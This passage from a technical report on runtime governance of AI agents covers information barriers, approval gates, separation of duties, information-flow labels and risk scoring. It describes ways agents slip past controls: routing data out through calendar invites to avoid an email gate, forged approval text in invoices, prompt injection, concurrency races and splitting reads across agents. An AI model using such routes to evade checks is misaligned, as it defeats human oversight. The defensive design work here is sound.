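An engine does need shared state when an agent's side of the wall depends on what that agent has done. This happens if a research agent that any department may use replaces the trading agent. Before the advisory agent sends it a question about the target, the engine has to check whether the research agent is already working for the traders. Before the research agent answers a trader, the engine has to check whether any agent that sent it questions had read deal files. Both checks depend on another agent's path. The engine also needs shared state when one analyst runs several agents, because the wall applies to the analyst and each agent's path contains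 only part of what the analyst may learn.

Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping such facts in a ledger. For each active task, the ledger records which sides of which walls the agent has touched, the highest sensitivity of the data it has read, and which agents have delegated work to one another. When a delegated task ends, at least the wall and sensitivity records should pass back to the agent that requested the task. They consider it an unsolved problem how much else should pass back.

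A request also has to carry the sending agent's record. Otherwise, the research agent's record would stay clean even after it read a question from an agent that had seen the memo. The engine could attach the record to the message instead of looking it up in a ledger, but the sending agent should not be the one to attach it, because it might leave it out.

These records are enough for the engine to determine when to block, but they do not establish whether information leaked. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers one agent that can read a deal room and another that can message a trading desk. A log of their actions, all permitted, does not show whether the barrier held. Janssen argues that the record has to identify which side of the wall each source and recipient is on, and link what the second agent sent to what the first agent read. An engine can operate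 without that link by blocking every message that might carry deal information, but a compliance officer needs it to tell a regulator whether the desk actually received any.

Even a record with both features cannot trace information through a summary that drops its sources, through a model's internal workings, or through a person who reads one screen and types into another. Janssen has designed an experiment in which expert panels would try to decide such cases from plain logs and from fuller records, but has not reported results, so for now the claim is supported only by argument.

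### When two agents read at the same moment

Shared state is useful only if it is up to date when the engine reads it. Suppose an analyst at the advisory firm has two agents working at once, and the engine keeps one wall record for the analyst:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | The analyst's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests Bank A's file; the engine finds no conflict | | No bank chosen |
| 2 | | Requests Bank B's file; the engine finds no conflict | No bank chosen |
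| 3 | Reads Bank A's file | | Bank A |
| 4 | | Reads Bank B's file | Bank A and Bank B |

The wall has failed even though each check was correct when the engine made it. Bui, Stoller and Sharma, in *Fast Distributed Evaluation of Stateful Attribute-Based Access Control Policies*, describe the same race with a devious user who sends the two requests to different servers. Decat, Lagaisse and Joosen warn that people can exploit simultaneous requests to gain access that a history-based rule should deny them. Agents can cause this race without anyone intending it, because a program that divides a research task among several agents to save time will naturally send requests together.

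Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, sent 256 simultaneous transfers against a budget with room for 50. Engines that checked the budget first and recorded the spending afterwards let about 80 through, while every method that kept the check and the update together let through exactly 50. The test used budgets rather than information barriers and deliberately made every request compete for the same money, so it does not indicate how often a barrier would fail in ordinary use. But a barrier has the same gap between checking and recording, and it has less room for error because one wrongly permitted read breaches it.

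The engine can close the gap by making its decisions serialisable, which means the outcome must be the same as if it had handled the requests one at a time, in some order. Either bank may come first. When the engine handles the second request, the record already names the first bank, so the engine refuses the request.

It also matters when the engine updates the record. Kaptein and colleagues would update their ledger after a step completes, which leaves the record out of date during the read. Brewer and Nash update N when the system grants the request, which is safer for a wall. If the read then fails, the analyst loses access to a competitor's files unnecessarily, but nobody has learned anything they shouldn't.

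The simplest way to guarantee a serialisable result is a single lock that allows only one request at a time across the firm. Giving each analyst's record its own lock reduces waiting, because different analysts' agents never block each other. Peng and Wu compared these approaches on budget transfers spread over 16 separate records. When each transfer needed 10 milliseconds of protected work, the single lock handled 52.7 transfers a second and the separate locks handled 86.4. With no such work, the single lock was slightly faster because managing separate locks adds some overhead.

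Strict consistency takes more time and network traffic when several servers share decisions. Bui and colleagues tested two methods that both guarantee serialisable decisions, in a setup that imitated about ten coordinating servers. Their own method averaged 37.7 milliseconds and 3.8 network messages per request, while an earlier method by Decat and colleagues averaged 91.1 milliseconds and 5.6 messages. These times cover the whole decision, including rule evaluation in fairly slow Python code, so strict consistency accounts for only part of them.

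Kaptein and colleagues consider eventual consistency, in which updates reach every server after a short delay, sufficient for most rules, but say that the most sensitive barriers may need strict consistency. The engine they describe comes from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. It uses eventual consistency, and they acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. That weakness seems hard to justify for information barriers, because the 40 to 90 millisecond delay of a strict check is usually much shorter than the time an agent spends waiting for its language model. The engine could also limit strict checks to requests for files behind a barrier and use eventual consistency for everything else.

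Locks protect only the requests that pass through the engine. Peng and Wu's guarantee fails if an administrator's script or another tool changes the same records directly. Similarly, an agent can read a copy of Bank B's file in a shared folder outside the engine's control without adding an entry to the analyst's record.

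## Approval gates: what must be remembered about a yes

An earlier event blocks an action under an information barrier but permits it under an approval gate, so mistakes in the record have different consequences. If the engine loses an approval, someone has to approve again, but if it records too loosely what was approved, the agent can do something nobody agreed to.

### The simplest rule

The simplest gate requires an approval somewhere earlier on the path. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, can express this in one line. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* gives the version for destructive actions, such as deleting a record:

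□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The formula requires that whenever the agent proposes to destroy something, an approval of it is already on the path. The square □ means "always", so what follows it must hold at every step of the path. ∀a means "for every a", where a is whatever links the action to its approval. destructive(a) is true at a step where the agent proposes a destructive action on a, and approved(a) is true at a step where someone approves it. The arrow → means "implies", and the filled diamond ◆ means "once in the past".

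What this formula can detect depends on what *a* stands for. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied it to recorded runs, which hardly ever contain approvals, and used only the run number as *a*. In run 395, the agent called a tool named "confirm for deletion" and then a delete tool. The monitor raised no alarm, and it would have raised none even if the confirmation had been for a different record.

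Kaptein and colleagues propose an approval rule that is just as loose, because any human approval on the path permits everything the agent later sends outside.

### What the approval has to record

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a commercial design company runs its coding agents, treats an approval as a receipt with seven fields: who approved, the action, its target, the version of the work, the scope of the permission, the time, and whether anyone has used the receipt. The receipt is valid only if the approver is on a trusted list, the target and version match the current ones, the action is within scope, and the receipt is unused and recent enough.

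The approver's identity matters because agents read a lot of text that other people wrote, and that text can include false claims of approval. An invoice might contain the sentence "Your finance director has approved this payment". *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system for checking agents' tool calls, does not accept text in tool outputs as evidence. An ordinary access token is not enough either. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a working draft for an internet standard, points out that some existing tokens establish which program is calling, which is different from showing that a named person authorised one exact action.

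An approval also has to specify its target. For payments, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes tying each approval to the exact payee and amount. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, is stricter. Each permit matches one operation with exact arguments, and even identical text needs a new approval if it is stored under a new reference. This makes it hard to substitute something the reviewer didn't approve, but the reviewer may have to approve the same message twice. An approval can also cover only part of a request, as when a manager accepts three of five invoices. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) includes the approved subset among the details that must be preserved when one agent hands work to another.

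To enforce an expiry on consent, a system must record when the consent was given. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested a rule that data may leave only within 24 hours of consent. The monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours, unless someone had consented again in the meantime. Kekatos and colleagues wrote the test logs themselves, so the test shows that the notation can express the rule, but not how well it works in a firm.

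Under the simple rule, an approval also never runs out, because "once approved" stays true after the agent has acted. The agent could therefore pay one approved invoice twice. This can happen by accident, because software often repeats a request when it gets no reply, even though the first payment may have gone through. Single-use permits don't prevent this if a retry or a new session can obtain a second permit from the same human decision. The design in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) therefore keeps one durable record for each pair of action and confirmation, which every retry must use. Someone who wants to allow five identical actions can approve a budget of five.

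Finally, an approver may change their mind, or someone may edit the request. "Once in the past" can't express either, but *LEANGUARD* also offers an operator called "since", which requires a condition to have held continuously from an earlier event until now. With it, a stronger rule for payments can be written as

□ ∀i, r, m. (pay(i, r, m) → (¬void(i) S[≤24h] approved(i, r, m)))

Here i is the payment request, r the recipient and m the amount. The sign ¬ means "not", and S means "since", with a limit of 24 hours. The condition void(i) becomes true when someone edits the request or withdraws the approval, or when the engine releases a payment under that approval. The agent may pay only if a trusted person approved this request, recipient and amount within the last 24 hours and nothing has voided the approval since.

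### Changes while the agent waits

People take time to answer an approval request, and the agent or its surroundings may change before they do. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that saves the complete tool call when it asks for approval and runs that saved copy once approved, so the agent can't change an amount, for example, while a manager is reading the request.

The saved call can still become wrong if the facts around it change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a manager who approves a vendor's invoice before the company blocks that vendor. The invoice hasn't changed, but the manager might not approve it now. The paper's design ties the approval to the state of the relevant records as well as to the call, so blocking the vendor voids the approval.

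The agent may also carry on with other tasks while it waits for approval. Suppose the bank's agent submits an email and then opens the takeover memo. The saved email can't contain anything from the memo, so the engine could reasonably apply the information barrier to the path as it stood when the agent submitted the email. But the engine has to use current records to check whether the recipient is still a client. An "approved" flag with no time or version doesn't let the engine treat these two checks differently.

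At the company that Pang and colleagues studied, each code approval applies to one exact version. In one case, a new change arrived after approval, and the workflow blocked reuse of both the approval and the earlier test results. Five pull requests (proposed code changes) reached this stage. Three went on to a test release and two stopped before merging, which is a small record from one company. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a change could still arrive between the check and the update of the record, the same kind of race that can breach an information barrier.

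### A payment that needs three people

Suppose a payment needs a preparer, a manager and a finance officer, in that order. All three must be different people, and the agent must pay within 24 hours of the preparer's submission. The engine can track the payment through five states:

| State | What the engine stores | What moves the payment forward |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Nothing | A preparer submits the payment |
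| Prepared | Preparer, recipient, amount and time | A manager other than the preparer approves |
| Manager approved | The same, plus the manager | A finance officer who is neither of them approves |
| Ready | The same, plus the finance officer | The agent pays |
| Paid | The completed payment and its used approvals | Nothing |

If 24 hours pass before payment, the engine returns the request to Draft. If someone edits it at any point after submission, the engine returns it to Prepared, records the editor as the new preparer and restarts the 24-hour period.

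At nine on Monday, Ana submits a payment of 12,000. Ben approves it as manager at eleven, and Chloe approves it as finance officer at two, so the payment is ready. At three, someone changes the amount to 21,000.

An engine that checked only whether a manager and a finance officer had each approved at some point would release the 21,000. In the table's scheme, the payment goes back to Prepared, because neither Ben nor Chloe has agreed to that amount. If Ana made the edit, Ben and Chloe can both approve again. If Ben made it, he is now the preparer and can't also approve as manager.

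The engine therefore has to store names as well as the stage of the payment. If it records only that two people have signed, it can't determine whether Chloe may sign next, because she might be one of the two. When an agent prepares or edits the payment, the engine should record the name of the person the agent is working for. Otherwise, Ana could ask an agent to prepare the payment and then approve it herself.

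Not every edit requires a new approval. If Ben and Chloe approve any amount up to 12,000 for this invoice, their receipts still cover a correction to 11,900. A firm that allows such leeway will ask its approvers fewer questions but give up some control over the details.

### Separation of duties and who is left to sign

The requirement for different people is called separation of duties. Bookkeepers used it long before computers, and Clark and Wilson brought it into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records than about secrecy, the main concern of military systems. In their example, different people order goods, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise payment. The company's records should then match what happened unless some of those people conspire.

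Giving two agents different names doesn't provide the same protection. Pang and colleagues warn that a reviewing agent with the same premises and context as the agent that did the work may simply restate its conclusion. Two agents built on one model can also make the same mistakes without colluding. In the payment example, a second agent could check the arithmetic but would be a poor replacement for Chloe.

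Separation of duties can also leave a task with nobody able to finish it. Suppose Ana and Ben may prepare payments, Ben and Chloe may approve them as managers, and Chloe is the only finance officer. The payment can go through if Ana prepares it, Ben approves it and Chloe signs last. If Ben prepares it, only Chloe can approve it as manager, and then nobody is left to sign as finance officer. Ben's edit at three o'clock causes this deadlock. The engine could prevent it by refusing the edit, even though Ben normally has permission to prepare payments.

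The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether the available people can complete every step under the rules. When every step needs a different person, as here, it is a matching problem, which computers solve quickly even for large firms. It becomes hard in general when only some pairs of steps need different people.

To see why, suppose three employees may each perform any step. If each step is a point, and two points are linked when the rules require different people for them, then assigning the employees is the same as colouring the points with three colours so that no linked points match. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case, and finding one would also give fast methods for a huge range of other hard problems.

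Approval chains are usually short, which makes the problem manageable. With 100 employees and 10 steps, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, ways to assign employees to steps. But if the only rules require different people for certain steps, the engine can set aside any step that has at least 10 authorised people, because the other nine steps can take at most nine of them. Each remaining step has at most nine candidates, which leaves at most 9¹⁰ assignments to try, or about 3.5 billion. Ordinary search methods can skip most of those.

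### Attaching the gate to the effect

A gate on the email tool covers only one way of sending information outside the firm. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes an agent that needs approval to send external email. The agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar software sends that person an invitation containing the meeting details without triggering the gate.

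Tallam would gate the ability to send information externally, whichever tool the agent uses. The engine must then check the tool's arguments too, since scheduling a meeting has an external effect only when the guest list includes someone outside the organization. For the bank's agent, the same gate should cover sharing links to files and submitting forms on other companies' websites.

Tallam claims that an agent can't evade such a gate by choosing another tool, but this is true only if someone has correctly identified every tool's effects. The calendar case is a worked example that wasn't tested with a live agent. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) states the requirement more formally: any sequence of steps that can produce an effect equivalent to a governed action must go through that action's authorisation. This is hard to guarantee for an agent that can write its own programs. A cautious firm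 would have the engine refuse any tool whose effects nobody has reviewed.

Approvals can describe effects too. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, the approval lists the records the agent may change, the changes it may make and what must stay the same. For example, an approval to cancel an order might let the agent cancel the unshipped items but not change the shipped ones. The system then compares the observed changes with the approved ones. This can catch a tool that did more than the approver expected, but it can't undo a sent email, so the gate is still needed.

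### Whether a person's approval should settle the matter

Kaptein and colleagues argue that sending every risky action to a person cannot replace the other rules, because approval is only a step that the rules may call for. Something still has to decide when to ask, what to show the reviewer and which later actions the answer allows. They also argue that large numbers of agents would produce more requests than people can review carefully, and that an agent could reach the gate through a series of harmless-looking steps that together break a rule.

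A request to approve the bank's email should therefore mention that the agent opened the takeover memo and that the trading desk is on the other side of the information barrier, because the draft shows neither.

But a person may have information that the engine lacks. For example, the company may have announced the takeover an hour ago, and nobody has cleared the deal flag yet. Kaptein and colleagues accept that someone who sees the whole path can use judgement that no policy function can replicate. This is a good reason to let people correct a rule's result in some cases, so the practical disagreement is about which rules an approval may override.

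*Agenra* sets a strict rule that a protected call must have a matching permit and also pass the ordinary policy checks, so approval can't authorize an action that another rule forbids. It proves that every protected call meets both conditions, provided that the approvals come from a trusted source, every call passes through the engine, and the engine handles calls one at a time.

For an information barrier, the strict position seems right. If the bid is public, a compliance officer should clear the deal flag and record why. The engine will then treat later emails correctly as well, and an auditor can check the reason. Approving one email as an exception would leave the outdated flag in place. An exception makes more sense when the context applies to only one message. Tallam also allows a reviewer to return a narrower permission instead of a yes or no, which at the bank could mean sending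 the report to the client but not to the trading desk.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by what it is for. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

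The article does not generally require someone to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must normally separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Kaptein and colleagues describe a pause for human approval as a direct way to implement Article 14. They add that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of the article but defeat its purpose. It may not satisfy even the letter, because Article 14 explicitly mentions over-reliance, and a person who approves hundreds of requests without reading them is not overseeing the agent effectively. An approval gate also meets only part of the duty, since the overseer must be able to stop an agent between approvals.

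Writing in March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues expected the high-risk duties to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but for the regulated products the European Commission may limit some duties, including those in Article 14, where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

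Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready, and advises companies not to plan on another extension. Annex III covers recruitment, creditworthiness assessments and the pricing of life and health insurance, among other uses. An agent that assesses people's loan applications would therefore normally be high-risk, while one that only emails portfolio reports probably would not. The duties generally apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A firm whose agent gains new tools every few weeks will have to judge when those additions amount to a significant change.

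## Sensitivity thresholds: labels, running maximums and totals

An approval is either on record or missing, but sensitivity comes in degrees. To apply a sensitivity threshold, the policy engine has to reduce everything the agent has read to one measure and compare it with what the agent now wants to send. The simplest measure is the highest level seen so far, one of the three facts that the engine stores for the bank's agent. If levels run from 0 for public to 3 for restricted, and the i-th item the agent reads has level ℓᵢ, the engine stores

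hᵢ = max(hᵢ₋₁, ℓᵢ), starting from h₀ = 0.

A threshold rule might forbid the agent from emailing anyone outside the firm once this running maximum reaches 3. The maximum never falls, so an agent that opens the takeover memo at 9 a.m. is still restricted at 5 p.m., however many public documents it reads in between.

### The high-water mark

*Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) describes this running maximum for a computer shared at the same time by people with different military clearances. Each file had one of four levels, from unclassified to top secret, and could belong to up to 16 compartments, which restricted access by project or subject. When a user's job opened a file, the system raised the job's recorded level to match the file's if the file's was higher, and added the file's compartments to the job's list. Weissman called the result the high-water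 mark, comparing it to the ring that water leaves around a bathtub.

ADEPT-50 used the mark to label new files, not to block actions. Most new files draw on existing ones, so each new file took the mark of the job that created it. The system updated the label when the user closed the file, so if someone began a report, opened a secret file and then finished the report, the report became secret too. Weissman acknowledged that this tended to overclassify files created late in a job, because by then the mark covered everything the user had opened since logging in.

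A stricter version of the scheme also relabels existing files when someone opens them alongside more sensitive ones. The standard example of the problem this causes is a shared dictionary. When someone writing a confidential document looks up a word, the dictionary becomes confidential. When someone writing a top-secret briefing checks a spelling, it becomes top secret, and most of the staff can no longer open it, although nobody ever put a secret in it. ADEPT-50 avoided this by leaving the labels of existing files fixed, but a malicious program could then copy secret text into an existing unclassified file.

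Agents can recreate the dictionary problem through a shared memory store. Suppose an agent that has read the takeover memo saves a note about how to lay out client reports. The note becomes restricted, and so does every agent that later reads it.

### How labels combine

Levels alone are too crude for the bank's email. The client's records are confidential, so a threshold at confidential would stop the bank from sending clients reports on their own holdings. A label that lists who may read each item handles this better. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, use such lists together with labels for how far an item can be trusted:

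| Kind of label | First item | Second item | Anything based on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Confidential | Restricted | Restricted |
| Permitted readers | Client, adviser, trading desk, compliance | Deal team, compliance | Compliance |
| Trust | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |

The label in the last column is the join of the other two, meaning the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each. For levels, the join is the maximum. For lists of permitted readers, it is their overlap, since only someone who may read both items may read a text based on both.

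The readers' row describes the bank's email. The client's records have the longer list of readers, and the takeover memo has the shorter one. The same label lets the report go to the client and the trading desk if the agent has read only the records, but restricts it to the compliance department once the agent has read the memo.

The result of a join doesn't depend on the order of the items or how often they repeat, so the engine can store one label for the whole path. Each join can tighten the label but never loosen it. *APPA* (2026), another system that labels an agent's path, combines readers and trust in this way and proves that the label can tighten only a limited number of times. With ten possible readers, for instance, the list can shrink at most ten times, after which nobody may read what the agent writes.

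### FIDES and its hidden variables

Costa and colleagues build these labels into FIDES, a planner for agents. The planner is the part of the control program that receives each new message and then either queries the model, calls a tool or finishes the task. In the basic version, it works as follows:

1. The planner adds the newest message to the history and joins the message's label to the history's label.
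2. It sends the history to the model. The model's reply takes the label of the whole history.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the call and each of its arguments take the reply's label.
4. The engine checks those labels against the firm's policy. If the call fails the check, the tool doesn't run.
5. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result takes the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and any data the tool read, and the planner returns to the start.

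Costa and colleagues give two example policies. The first allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. This protects against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The second allows an action that sends information only if every recipient is on the information's list of permitted readers.

The basic planner has the same weakness as the high-water mark. If one search returns the takeover memo, the whole history becomes restricted, and the bank's report can't go out even if the model ignores the memo. FIDES therefore keeps such material out of the model's context. When a tool returns a result, the planner checks the label on each part. If a part would make the history's label more restrictive, the planner stores it as a variable in its own memory and gives the model only the variable's name. It shows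 the model the other parts in full.

In the bank's case, the model would see the client's records, the prices and a variable name, such as "search result 0", in place of the memo. It could write the report from the records and prices, and the email would pass the check. It could also put the variable name in an email. The planner would then replace the name with the memo's text and attach the memo's label, and the engine would allow the email to compliance but not to the client.

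When the agent can't continue without knowing what a variable contains, FIDES lets the model open the variable, which adds the contents and their label to the history. Alternatively, the model can send a question about the variable to an isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the labels of everything the isolated model read, so passing a secret through a second model doesn't remove its label.

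The planner can also limit the form of the isolated model's answer, for example to yes or no, and record the form in the label. A firm's policy may then treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text because it carries at most one bit of information. This works well against prompt injection, since an attacker can't fit instructions into a "yes". It is much less safe for confidentiality, because a yes-or-no answer to "Is there an unannounced bid for this company?" can reveal the bank's secret. A firm that uses this option should probably restrict it to trust labels, or approve particular questions in advance.

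FIDES also doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Its guarantee applies to data that the agent copies or passes along. For example, the model might guess something from the fact that a search about a price jump returned a document it isn't allowed to see. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads anything secret. *SPA* (2026) closes part of the gap for agents that write out a plan before acting. If a step runs only when some confidential condition is true, the step takes the condition's label, even if the text it sends is harmless.

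In the paper's tests, the planner hid data only because it was untrusted, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the variables would protect confidential data such as a takeover memo. Microsoft has since released FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, May 2026). Microsoft's documentation lists the confidentiality labels as public, private and user-identity. A "private" label would not separate the deal team from the trading desk, so a bank would need the paper's finer reader lists.

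### Label creep and declassification

Hiding data delays a wider problem that security researchers call label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes it as labels that only ever rise, spread through a system and make it steadily less useful. The top-secret dictionary is an example. The paper's remedies are to design the system so that labels spread less and to lower labels through declassification. Its simulations suggest that good design helps but can't prevent the loss of usefulness on its own.

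A language model makes label creep worse because any part of its context may have influenced any part of its output. In ordinary software, an engineer can read the code and see that a total depends on only two columns of a spreadsheet, so the total needs only those columns' labels. No code shows which inputs a model's output depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of all the model's inputs. Under that assumption, if an agent reads forty documents and then writes one sentence about the weather, the sentence carries the labels of all forty.

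*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs reached the output and drops the labels of the others. Costa and colleagues describe a different method, by Siddiqui and colleagues, that picks out the messages that influenced a reply and has the model rewrite the reply from those messages alone. The rewritten reply can carry fewer labels because the model did not have the other messages while writing it. This is a stronger reason to drop labels than an estimate, although the choice of which messages to keep may itself depend on the secret ones.

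Declassification is the authorised lowering of a label. It is fairly easy when the secret has expired, because nobody has to examine what any agent wrote. For example, a compliance officer can clear the deal flag after a bid becomes public. Declassification is also manageable when the same fixed calculation produces every output. A bank could check once that an average over 5,000 accounts reveals almost nothing about any one of them, and then let its software lower the label on every such average.

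Neither shortcut works for a model's free text. Each summary is different, so someone has to review each one, and its wording doesn't show what influenced it, as with Monday's and Tuesday's identical emails. Asking the model whether it used the memo isn't reliable, because the model may be wrong or an attacker may have manipulated it. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for groups of agents, therefore keeps each label until the action meets an explicit release rule, and a model's explanation can't remove a label.

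If creep leaves most labels too high, staff will spend much of their time lowering them, and a careless or dishonest decision will be hard to spot among the routine ones. A firm that relies on declassification therefore has a reason to keep labels accurate from the start, rather than have the engine assign high ones out of caution.

### When a maximum misses the secret

A running maximum can also be too low. Suppose an agent at the bank reads four documents labelled internal: a hotel booking for the deal team, a meeting-room booking in the name of a takeover lawyer, a request for a company's last five annual reports, and a calendar entry for that company's finance director. Each is harmless alone, but together they strongly suggest a bid, and the running maximum still stays at internal. Military planners have the same problem with supplies. Jet fuel is no secret, but the amount going to one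 airbase may reveal an operation.

The maximum also doesn't reflect quantity. An agent that has read one client's address has the same label as an agent that has read 10,000, although a leak by the second would be far more serious.

A total measures how much sensitive material an agent has read. The bank could give each internal document 1 point and each confidential document 5, and require approval for outside emails once an agent reaches 20. Twenty internal documents or four confidential ones would trigger the rule. A total takes somewhat more memory than a maximum, because the engine has to store which documents it has counted so that it doesn't count a reopened document twice. The engine also needs state shared across agents, because otherwise a user could stay under the limit by dividing the reading among ten agents.

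The points are guesses, and the total would still not flag the takeover, because the four documents add up to only 4 points. A rule about specific combinations is better if the bank knows which ones are dangerous. For example, the engine could raise the label to restricted once an agent has read both the deal team's travel and its requests for company reports. But nobody can list every combination from which a clever reader or a capable model might infer a secret.

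*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each labelled input. An engine could then add up those estimates across a task and stop when the total reaches a limit. A proven method exists for statistics about groups of people, but nobody yet has a reliable way to make the estimates for free text.

### The privacy budget

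Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the answers to questions about a set of data can reveal about any one person in it. The system adds random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ only in one person's record, and let M be the procedure that produces the noisy answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

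A small ε means that any answer is almost as likely with one version of the record as with the other, so it reveals little about that person. If someone asks several questions and the system draws fresh noise each time, the probability ratios multiply, so the exponents add. Answers with ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are together (ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃)-differentially private. A firm can set a budget for the total ε and refuse further questions once the answers have used it up.

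Suppose the bank's agents may ask how many clients hold a certain share. One client changes the count by at most 1, and noise with an average size of 4, from what statisticians call a Laplace distribution, gives ε = 0.25 for each answer. With a budget of 1, the engine allows four answers:

| Answer | Total ε | Largest ε so far | Most the odds about one client can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.28 times |
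| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.65 times |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.12 times |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.72 times |

An outsider who initially put the chance that a particular client held the share at 50% could raise that estimate to at most 73% after seeing all four answers. The engine rejects the fifth question.

A rule based on the maximum would never block a query, because the largest single ε stays at 0.25. Someone could ask the same question 400 times and average the answers. The noise would largely cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 0.3, which is usually small enough to reveal the exact count. Anyone who already knew the holdings of all the other clients could then work out the remaining client's.

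The budget has to apply to each set of data rather than each task, because a hundred tasks that each started with a fresh budget of 1 could use 100 in total. The engine therefore needs one running total for each set of data, covering every agent whose answers may reach the same people.

This precision comes from the noise, so it doesn't extend to an agent that reads documents. One that opens the takeover memo sees the exact text, so no finite ε applies. The guarantee also protects individual records within a large group, while a planned takeover is a single fact about one company. A bank could use a privacy budget for a tool that answers statistical questions about its clients, but it would still need labels for its files.

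### Scores between 0 and 1

Kaptein and colleagues turn the running maximum into a score. When an agent proposes to send data outside the firm, their data exfiltration rule returns the highest sensitivity level the agent has seen so far divided by the highest level possible. For any other action, it returns 0. With levels from 0 to 3, an email to an outsider scores 0 if the agent has read only public data, 0.33 after it reads internal data, 0.67 after confidential data and 1 after the takeover memo. The firm can allow actions with low scores, pause those with medium scores for review and block those with high scores.

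The policy function requires the probability of a violation, but this score can't be a true probability because it depends on how the firm numbers its levels. If the bank numbered the same four levels 0, 1, 5 and 10, an email sent after the agent accessed confidential data would score 0.5 instead of 0.67, although the risk would be the same. The rule also ignores who receives the email. A report on a client's own holdings scores 0.67 whether it goes to that client or to a stranger.

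Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the scores in Kyvvu's engine indicate how serious a concern is and that nobody has calibrated them. If they were calibrated, about 70% of the actions that score 0.7 would turn out to be violations. Checking this takes many recorded runs in which reviewers have marked the real violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say such records don't yet exist at the necessary scale. They call this the central open problem of their framework.

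The lack of calibration matters more when the engine combines scores. If rule j gives a proposed action the score πⱼ, the combined score is

v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ).

The product is the chance that the action breaks none of the rules, so v is the chance that it breaks at least one. With ten rules that each score 0.1, v is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and seven such rules are enough to push it above 0.5. A firm that blocks actions above 0.5 would block this one, although its risk under each rule is low.

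Multiplying the chances is correct only if the violations are independent, meaning that breaking one rule doesn't change the chance of breaking another. Kaptein and colleagues don't state this assumption. Without it, the combined probability for ten scores of 0.1 could be anywhere from 0.1, if all ten rules are always broken together, to 1, if no two ever are. Compliance rules often respond to the same fact. Opening the takeover memo raises the scores for a barrier rule, a sensitivity rule and perhaps a rule about unusual searches, so their violations tend to coincide and the formula will usually overstate the risk. In the extreme case, if a firm accidentally enters the same rule twice, the formula turns a score of 0.1 into 0.19.

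Rules that return only 0 or 1 avoid the difficulty, since v is then 1 if the action breaks any rule and 0 otherwise. Only two of Kaptein and colleagues' eight rules, data exfiltration and the step limit, return values in between, and the step limit's score rises steadily as the path gets longer. An email containing confidential data would score little more than 0.67 near the start of the task, but 1 − (0.33 × 0.5), or about 0.83, halfway to the limit. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that many low scores can add up to a block that no single rule would justify, and advise firms to log the scores of new rules for a while before enforcing them.

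### Scoring a whole task

Kaptein and colleagues also want a firm to limit risk across all its agents. They take the combined score at the last step of each task, add these scores and require the expected total to stay below a risk budget, B. With B = 0.1, the firm tolerates an average of 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment. The firm tries to do as much useful work as possible within that limit.

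Scoring a task by its last step alone can miss a violation. Suppose the bank's only rule is against data exfiltration, and the engine blocks scores above 0.8. An agent that has read confidential records emails a report to the wrong client. The email scores 0.67, so it goes through. The agent then saves a copy of the report in the bank's own files. This sends nothing outside the bank, so the step scores 0, and so does the whole task. In the reverse order, the same two actions would have given the task a final score of 0.67.

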